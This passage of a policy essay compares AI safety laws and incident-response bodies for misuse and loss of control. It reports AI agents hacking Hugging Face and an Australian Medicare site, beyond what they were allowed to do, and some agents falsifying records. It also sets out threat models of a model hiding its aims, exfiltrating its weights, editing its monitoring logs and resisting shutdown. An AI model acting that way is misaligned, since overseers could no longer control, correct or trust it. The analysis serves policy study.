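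Under one of the law's exceptions, a developer is not responsible for information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot excuse dangerous advice by pointing out that an open-weight model gives it too. Another exception covers lawful activity by the federal government. This excludes some of the cases that most worry people who fear a permanent dictatorship, since a government could change the law and then use an obedient AI to entrench itself lawfully.

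### If the first disaster is the last

SB 53's requirements apply before 50 deaths have occurred, because a catastrophic risk is a forecast. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan and follow it. The plan must cover how they test for dangerous abilities, secure unreleased weights, and decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also address the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight.

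These are good subjects for a law meant to prevent takeover, and they do not depend on an earlier, smaller disaster. But the developer decides what the plan says. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. It could also weaken a good plan later, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

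A maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to need a plan. Bad publicity and the loss of employees' trust may deter developers more than the fine does.

Other parts of the law apply only after something goes wrong. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," a term that legislators narrowed considerably between July and September.

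| What happens | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights, but nobody is hurt | Incident | Not an incident on that ground alone |
| A model escapes control and damages property, but nobody is hurt | Incident | Probably only if the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Incident | Incident only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
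| A model escapes control and one person dies | Incident | Incident |

SB 53's final wording fits mass-casualty prevention better than extinction prevention. Counting deaths and injuries is a reasonable way to tell serious accidents from minor ones when accidents come in many sizes. But a misaligned model waiting for a good opportunity might hurt nobody until it was strong enough to succeed. Its most important early move could be copying its weights to a machine outside the company, which the law would count as an incident only if someone was injured or the model had used deception in a sufficiently alarming way.

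OpenAI's agents hurt nobody in the Hugging Face break-in, so whether it met the definition depends mostly on the deception clause. Some of the agents falsified records, and the exception for tests might not apply because the exercise tested hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on the test and that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in was the year's clearest warning, so a definition that might not cover it is too narrow for anyone worried about AI takeover.

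Punishing companies after a disaster has the same weakness in a more extreme form. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic preferred "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement." It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused, because the best ways to prevent them were still unclear. This approach makes sense for a disaster that kills 200 people, because the families can sue, other companies see what it costs, and legislators learn which precautions would have worked. None of this can happen after extinction, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a company that expected a takeover to destroy both it and the courts.

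### Naming the danger instead of counting the dead

Legislators could avoid some of these difficulties by listing the dangers a developer must address, regardless of how many people might die. The EU took this approach in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must assess loss of control even if it doubts that a single incident would kill 50 people.

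*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the policy proposal behind the company's draft bill, combines the two approaches. It keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk but would have developers test for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. Automated research doesn't kill anyone directly, but Anthropic includes it because it could speed up or worsen the other three risks. The framework would also count any unauthorized copying of a model's weights as an incident, even if nobody is injured.

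A list of dangers can be too vague, however. People can disagree about what losing control means, whereas a court can count deaths and add up financial losses. A list also becomes outdated if the worst danger turns out to be one it omits. SB 1047's fourth category, other harms of comparable severity, was meant to cover such omissions, but it also left developers less certain about what the law required. For takeover, it is probably better to have a named danger trigger duties early and to reserve the casualty threshold for heavier penalties.

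### Is the threshold a vehicle for fears of extinction?

One theory is that people who feared extinction wanted these laws and talked about mass casualties because that would win support more easily. SB 1047 offers some evidence for this theory. One of its three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Center for AI Safety had organized the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 opened with a letter from AI company employees about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction," and called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger.

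But the motive was hardly secret, since it appears on the first page of an official analysis. In his own statement in the same document, Wiener wrote about guardrails for the largest models, progress in medicine and climate science, and a public computing cluster for researchers, but did not mention extinction. The other two sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, were not founded to prevent extinction.

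The text of the laws also fits poorly with the theory that they were really about takeover. Both California bills put weapons first, and a clause about giving a person expert help with a weapon would be an odd centerpiece for a takeover law. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 did not list evading control as a separate kind of critical harm. That wording appeared in SB 53, after Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on the list of sponsors.

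Later supporters had other reasons. Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had persuaded her to back the federal draft, according to LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law. In the amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, the state's legislature said it intended "to create more transparency." California's legislature used the same words.

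Fear of extinction helped produce SB 1047 and probably made its supporters more determined, but it does not explain most of what the laws contain. Someone who considers AI takeover a fantasy could still want a developer to have a plan for keeping its model from helping terrorists. Writing about 51 deaths instead of eight billion also makes legal sense, because no one would be left to prosecute a developer after human extinction.

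Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that there was little evidence for SB 1047's catastrophic scenarios. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. The International AI Safety Report describes the underlying dilemma, in which acting on limited evidence may produce useless rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared if abilities jump suddenly.

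The break-ins of 2026 left Lofgren's objection weak against the clauses on hacking and also weakened it against the clauses on control. The objection is stronger against the weapons clause, because the laboratory trials had mixed results, and it is still a fair description of what anyone knows about a lethal takeover.

The economist James Broughel argued that SB 1047 would not reduce existential risk at all. His view has some support. Under the June 2024 text, developers would have written their own safety protocols and judged their own risks until outside audits began in 2028, and a state law cannot control what a foreign government builds. But the bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk, and both measures address steps in the takeover chain. If Broughel's criticism of SB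 1047 is right, it applies even more to SB 53, which includes neither measure.

### Who can block a dangerous model?

A ban on release places a duty on the developer, but a government may also want the power to stop a model, particularly if it thinks the developer has misjudged the danger. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted, but only after harm or in response to an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no restrictions on deployment.

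Anthropic's draft bill would let the federal government block models under conditions that Politico reported and Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the familiar threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to bring the case to a federal judge in Washington, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

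Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A judge deciding whether to block a model would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or of the outside evaluators who had examined it. The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

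A rough calculation shows why Calvin's point matters so much for extinction. Suppose that suspending a model costs $4 billion. At $7 million per life, the cautious figure that Shulman and Thornley used, preventing 51 deaths is worth $357 million, so the suspension would cost too much even if it were certain to prevent them. At the same rate, the lives of everyone in the United States are worth about $2.3 quadrillion, so the suspension would be worthwhile if it removed a chance of extinction as small as 1 in 580,000. The threshold puts both dangers in one category, and a judge who looks mainly at the cost of the suspension has no reason to treat them differently.

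Taken alone, though, this reasoning would let a government block almost any model, because nobody can rule out such a small chance. A law has to require some evidence, or officials could use the power against companies they disliked. The export controls of June 2026 gave Anthropic reason to worry about such misuse. The difficult question is whether the law should require the harm to be imminent.

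Imminence is a poor test for takeover. A model with hidden aims might behave well for a year while it helped design its successor, and the successor might then take over. The best time to intervene would be during that year, when the danger was serious but not imminent. By the time a lawyer could prove that a takeover was imminent, a court order might no longer have any effect.

Imminence is also a poor test for biological attacks. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI help is hundreds of times the threshold, but it is based on a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic. Few judges would call that imminent, especially if the police knew of no plot. The test works best for a cyberattack already under way, but cyberattacks are the least likely of the three dangers to kill everyone.

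Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He added that the casualty threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. He also accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

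Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, answered that workplace hazards involve ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI could mean permanent loss of control. He noted that even under workplace safety law, an official can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He thinks it already does this in practice, without proper rules, and that the clumsy action against Claude Fable 5 damaged relations with American allies. He thinks a formal power with a quick appeal would be better for everyone.

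His case for suspending a model before a hearing depends on harm that nobody can undo, so it is persuasive for models that might take over and weaker for the rest. If a model's main danger is that it helps criminals hack, waiting a few days for a hearing will usually do limited harm, and a mistaken suspension could leave hospitals without a tool that finds flaws in their software.

Anthropic's June framework contained better options than its October draft. One would let an agency go to court if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little time or access. The agency would have to prove only that a proper evaluation had not been done, not that a disaster was close. In an emergency, a restriction could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

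That approach depends on evaluators who are willing to report unfavorable findings. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that under the October draft, which doesn't license evaluators and lets the companies pay them, evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failed containment and automated research, so a bill meant to prevent extinction could reasonably combine those provisions with the FRONTIER Act's rules for evaluators.

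## Can the same public bodies handle both kinds of emergency?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whether criminals had sent the agent or a developer had lost control of it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

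Officials who respond to an AI emergency often won't know at first whether a person or a model is causing it, which is a good reason for one public body to receive reports of both kinds of emergency. The case for a shared body weakens as the emergency goes on, because stopping a person requires different powers from stopping a model.

| Step | What an AI-assisted attack calls for | What a loss of control calls for |
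|---|---|---|
| Test models beforehand | Experts on weapons and hacking, some with security clearances | Researchers who study deception and escape, with access to unreleased models |
| Detect the incident | Reports from victims, hospitals and police | The developer's records of what its own models are doing |
| Triage it | An estimate of how many people are in danger now | An estimate of what the model could do next, even if nobody is hurt yet |
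| Find the cause | Detectives who can search homes and seize evidence | Engineers who can read the model's records and run copies of it |
| Contain it | Arrests, closed accounts, software fixes, quarantine | Power to shut the model down everywhere it runs |
| Recover | Medical care, repairs, prosecution | The same care and repairs, plus a search for surviving copies and hidden damage |

### Testing models beforehand

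The two best-known government testers both shifted their focus toward security in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. AISI still kept working on loss of control. It launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July, and in 2026 it ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took unauthorized actions.

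The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the examples. CAISI's hacking tests, such as the one it ran on GLM-5.3, still measure a skill that a model would need to escape, but not whether it would try.

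In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, would set standards that also cover loss of control and agents that escape their test environments. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be well suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). So one agency could oversee both kinds of test and use different people to run them.

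The agency would also need enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations because CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Progress recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year.

More money would not fix the timing of reviews, however. In August 2026 the Trump administration discussed a framework with the leading labs under which companies would submit models for government review 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework. A review before release makes sense for misuse, because most outsiders cannot use a model until it is released, but it can come too late to prevent a loss of control. An internal OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging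 Face, and another, never intended for release, broke into an Australian government website.

### Detecting an incident and reporting it

A large attack is usually obvious, because hospitals fill up or computers stop working. A developer losing control of a model might have weeks of warning in its own records, but only if somebody reads them. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it.

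Governments can see almost nothing inside these companies for themselves, so they rely on reporting rules. Under California's law, SB 53, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page links to the reporting portal, so in California both kinds of report already arrive in the same place.

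The weakness is in how the law defines an incident. AGORA's copy of the law lists four types, and three of them count only if harm has already happened: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a catastrophic risk that comes true. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, counts even if no one has been harmed.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that also covers near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

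The definition is narrow enough that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it. Under the proposed change, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organization's security and compromising its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

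The proposal would catch a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but it might miss a model that quietly copied itself to a rented server, because that would not require a break-in. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the change. It told California that its new safeguards had come at "great cost," and an expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought such rules could protect OpenAI's lead by burdening smaller rivals.

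SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement applies even if nobody has been hurt, so the summaries are more useful against AI takeover than most of the incident rules. The developers write the summaries, which are confidential.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses nearly the same four incident types but gives developers only 72 hours to report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. So a company can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which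 will need staff who understand both pathogens and runaway AI agents.

The EU has two sets of rules for serious AI incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a category based on what a system is used for, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025). Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving these models. Developers that sign the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists a 15-day deadline for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

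The European code counts a model copying out its own weights as a cybersecurity breach, so a developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. This makes the European rules better suited to an AI takeover than the American ones. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code does not specify the criteria for reporting a serious incident.

### The Medicare breach against each clock

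An incident in Australia shows how much these deadlines would achieve. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure and got into the non-public part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program, where it ran commands while looking for the answer. OpenAI said the model did not reach any individual patient's records (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). The Straits Times calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (*OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026).

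Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

1. **June 19:** the agent breaks in.
2. **August 12:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs.
3. **September 10:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
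4. **September 11:** staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
5. **September 15:** the agency confirms that the flaw is real.
6. **Nine days after the email:** the news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The table supposes that each rule had applied to the breach and that its clock started on August 12.

| Rule | Deadline | Would the breach have counted? |
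|---|---|---|
| California and New York, 24 hours | August 13 | No, because nobody's life was in danger |
| EU code, 2 days | August 14 | No, because the website kept working |
| New York, 72 hours | August 15 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the model does not seem to have deceived OpenAI |
| EU code, 5 days | August 17 | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California, 15 days | August 27 | Probably not, for the same reasons as in New York |
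| EU code, 15 days | August 27 | Probably not, unless the intrusion counted as serious harm to property or rights |
| California with OpenAI's change, 15 days | August 27 | Probably, because the model got past security and took internal files |

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. The five-day rule would have brought it forward by 24 days. But OpenAI did not record the incident until 54 days after the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that delay. A duty to monitor models during training, which OpenAI now supports, could have saved more time than any of the reporting deadlines.

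None of the rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, either. A report under the EU code goes to the European Commission's AI Office. California may pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. An AI agent on the internet can break into a computer in any country, so a victim abroad may have to rely on the company choosing to tell them.

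Early reports can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but less than three weeks later it published a statement listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This matters because an intruder with credentials may be able to come back. SB 53 allows a developer to correct a report but doesn't require it, while the EU code expects regular updates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

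Much of the delay had nothing to do with AI. A warning about a human hacker would have gone to the same inbox, and the same staff would have checked it. Australia could shorten those nine days by having someone on call who knows whom to tell, which would help in either kind of emergency.

### Sorting the reports and finding the cause

Broader reporting rules would produce more reports, and someone would have to decide which ones are urgent. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, identifies this triage as one of the main choices California must make as it puts the law into practice. It also urges the state to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. The law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

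An emergency office that handles both kinds of emergency would need staff who can assess a model that behaves strangely, as well as staff who can send help. Suppose the office receives two reports on the same morning. In one, criminals have used AI to shut down a hospital's computers, and doctors are moving patients. In the other, a company has found that a model altered its own monitoring records, and nobody is hurt. An officer trained on floods and cyberattacks would rightly send help to the hospital first. But the second incident could still be more dangerous, and to judge that, the officer would need to know how capable the model is, what else it can reach and whether it is still running.

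Definitions take a long time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions each year, including "frontier model." But "critical safety incident" isn't on its list, so the legislature would have to revise that definition itself.

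Separating jobs that sound alike also helps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) covers both misuse and loss of control and treats the three activities in its title as distinct tools. Companies that share a warning about a new jailbreak need to trust one another. A regulator that receives incident reports needs authority over the companies, and a response team needs to act quickly. The Forum warns that confusing these purposes produces systems too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight.

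The two kinds of investigation differ even more after triage. Detectives investigating an attack want to know who did it and what they intended. In the Hugging Face case there was no attacker to arrest, and the company's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The useful questions were technical, such as why the agents cooperated and why nobody noticed.

OpenAI answered some of these in a 37-page report, and it limited METR's investigation to the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). No public body led that work. California's attorney general opened his own investigation and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable," as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but this one took four months to begin, and being sued gives a company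 a reason to say as little as possible.

European regulators have tried to reduce that conflict. Under the Commission's guidance, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission also wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence is scattered and easily lost. Keeping records early matters more with a misaligned model than with a human attacker, because the model may be able to edit them.

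### Who can switch a model off?

Police and health agencies already have the powers they need to contain most attacks. They can arrest suspects, close laboratories and order quarantines. But stopping a model that is acting on its own requires shutting it down, which usually only the developer can do.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion and fought it, but it may also have been lucky. Fortune (2026) reports that it could overcome the attack only because many of the agents suddenly ceased to exist. METR and Redwood Research could not establish why, but they thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' tests without realizing what the agents were doing. A victim can keep blocking the routes that agents use to attack it, but it can't shut down thousands of agents running on someone else's computers.

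A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch." The Department of Homeland Security could order them to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A developer that ignored an order for 30 days could owe up to $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

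The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Since CISA already helps victims of ordinary cyberattacks, one department would then handle both kinds of emergency. That would make sense in the early hours, when nobody knows whether a criminal or a runaway model is responsible and the same order could stop either. Anthropic's draft bill would instead have the Commerce Department go to court first.

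The switch would not reach stolen or downloaded copies, and officials cannot order a shutdown until they know about the problem. Even OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. The switch would also be easier to use against misuse than against a takeover, because a chatbot that a terrorist is using won't resist being switched off, while a capable misaligned system might copy itself elsewhere first or persuade people that shutting it down would be a mistake.

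An emergency may cross borders too. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In an attack, such a channel could let one government assure the other that it was not responsible before either retaliates. In a loss of control, the governments would have to share more sensitive information, such as what the model can do and which data centers it might be using, and neither would want to tell a rival that. The channel also depends on companies telling their own governments quickly, and OpenAI took four weeks to tell a friendly government about the Medicare breach after recording it.

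Published plans cover cyberattacks and runaway AI better than the cases in between. CISA ran two exercises on AI-related cyber incidents in 2024 and published a guide to sharing information about them in January 2025. The guide is useful when a company and the government both want to stop an intruder. The RAND study that Barnett cites deals with an AI that has already spread across the internet. Officials would more likely face a case such as a company that isn't sure whether its model has escaped and doesn't want to turn off a product that millions of people use. An exercise on whether to turn off the product would be more useful than another one about a hacked power station.

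OpenAI has offered to help with part of this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behavior. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI will also pay for better cyber defenses and a local response task force. But a government should hesitate to rely on a response team funded by the company it may need to investigate.

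### Recovering

Suppose an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and sixty patients die. Doctors need the same beds and medicines whether the attacker was a misaligned AI agent or a criminal using a chatbot. Engineers also start the same way, by disconnecting the damaged machines and restoring data from backups. If the attacker was a criminal, the police can arrest him, and the hospital can fix the flaw he used and reopen.

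If an AI agent caused the damage, repairing the hospital's systems may be easier than investigating the agent. Investigators have to find out whether it left copies of itself on other machines and what the model did before anyone suspected it. If the model wrote software for other companies, inspected their security or helped train a newer model, any of that work could contain a flaw it left on purpose. Engineers might normally use AI to search that much code, but they could not safely use the same model or one it had helped build.

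Someone must then decide which AI systems can be used again. OpenAI faced a milder version of this decision in August 2026, when it judged that its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security. A company can make that decision about a model still under its control. After a real loss of control, the company would have a strong commercial reason to declare the danger over, so a public body should decide instead. That body would need staff who can examine the models and the authority to keep them switched off. CAISI could supply some of the expertise, but its evaluations don't carry that authority.

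Recovery is also worth much less to someone whose only goal is preventing extinction. After a pandemic or a cyberattack, hospitals and repair crews can save a large share of the people still in danger. They also make civilization more likely to recover fully, which was the uncertain part of Beckstead's comparison. After a successful takeover, people may have no power to rebuild, and after extinction there is nobody to help. A government concerned with mass casualties should therefore spend heavily on all six steps, while one concerned only with takeover would put most of its money into the first five.

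## Where do the two goals call for opposite policies?

Testing, security and emergency powers help to some degree against both misuse and takeover. People who support all three can still disagree about whether careful developers should hurry, how many people should control the strongest models, and which danger campaigners should emphasize to legislators.

### Should careful developers race?

simeon_c (2023), in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, argued that a developer should race if it worries mainly about misuse and considers itself more ethical than its rivals. Whoever controls the first AGI may gain enormous power over everyone else, so the developer won't want a rival it distrusts to get there first. There may also be a dangerous period when weaker models let many people make biological weapons and nobody yet has AI strong enough to stop them. Racing could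 shorten it. And because jailbreaks are hard to prevent, the developer might build as fast as possible internally while releasing as little as possible.

Someone who fears takeover would see that as close to the worst possible plan. A developer in a hurry has less time to understand its models and will tend to choose the easiest fix that works. simeon_c thinks this matters more for accidents than for misuse, because a company can limit misuse by limiting access, but limiting access doesn't protect the company from its own misaligned model.

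Still, simeon_c thought the two goals conflicted mostly over racing. Audits, licensing, private weights, limits on compute and resistance to jailbreaks all seemed useful against both dangers.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a similar argument for governments to race, then argues against it. Supporters of racing believe AGI is feasible soon and another country is racing to build it. They expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, which an authoritarian state might use to make its rule permanent. They also argue that faster progress could help alignment, since researchers need powerful models to study and later models could do some of the research.

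The paper illustrates the choice with a game between two countries. Higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

| What happens | Value according to supporters of racing | Value after the paper's revision |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival does not | 4 | 4 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the supporters' version, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because they think supporters underestimate its dangers.

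One danger is that safety researchers run out of time. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study models at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behavior also lose most of their value if a developer has too much to lose by stopping when a model fails. Laws and treaties take a long time to write, and AI models can't make rival governments trust each other.

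Racing could also kill many people without any misalignment. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. AI might find hidden nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting, and faster military decisions would leave less time to talk to the other side and de-escalate. So someone concerned only with mass casualties also has reasons to oppose racing.

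Winning may also bring less than supporters hope. A country with a small lead might not be able to dominate its rival, which could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers.

These are good arguments against starting a race, but weaker ones against joining one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and their revision leaves that order unchanged. Racing is still better than letting the rival race alone, unless a mutual race is worse than losing. They note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of the game and are unsure what a country should do if it knows its rival will race. Their case therefore depends on persuading or deterring the rival.

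In the comments on simeon_c's post, a commenter wanted to convince developers that racing was suicidal. Paul Christiano replied that one developer's extra speed adds only part of the risk, because someone else may cause the disaster anyway. A developer might conclude that racing raises the chance of doom by 0.03% for every 1% it adds to the developer's share of the future, and decide to race anyway. He thought it better to argue that the public should not tolerate such a risk, whatever a developer stands to gain. In 2023 he wrote that developers would need to stop racing if the chance of takeover were 10%, which is close to his recent estimate for a single year.

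### Protecting a lead without racing

A country that fears a hostile rival has options besides speeding up its AI development. Better security for model weights protects its lead without making its models more dangerous, and export controls slow the rival. A treaty capping training would slow everyone. If these measures work, they also reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety. The threat might prevent a race that ends in takeover. But if one nuclear power attacked another's data centers, the fighting could escalate and kill millions, so someone focused on preventing mass casualties has more reason to be wary of this plan than of better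 security.

People disagree about racing mostly because they estimate the risks differently. In Righetti's model of small groups of attackers, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose winning a race would prevent all of them for ten years, saving 120,000 lives. If an AI takeover would kill four billion people on average, as Greenblatt guesses, raising the risk of takeover by 0.003 percentage points would cancel that benefit. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore refuse to race to prevent these attacks, unless they consider takeover nearly impossible.

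A much larger misuse threat would change the answer. Suppose losing the race meant a 10% chance of an attack that killed a billion people, or 100 million expected deaths. To prevent those deaths, someone who counted all deaths could accept up to 2.5 percentage points of extra takeover risk. Someone who counted only extinction would accept no extra risk, because humanity would survive the attack, so in this case the goals themselves conflict.

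Many supporters of racing, though, are worried about a permanent dictatorship. A hostile state could dominate the world without killing many people, and preventing that would do little for either goal.

### Authorized misuse

Preventing dictatorship also complicates the argument for giving only a few people access to powerful models. In *Two different meanings of “misuse”*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two dangers. One is that AI lets weak groups do enormous harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to make biological weapons and failed, but a similar group with AI might succeed. The other is that people who are already powerful use AI to gain control over everyone else.

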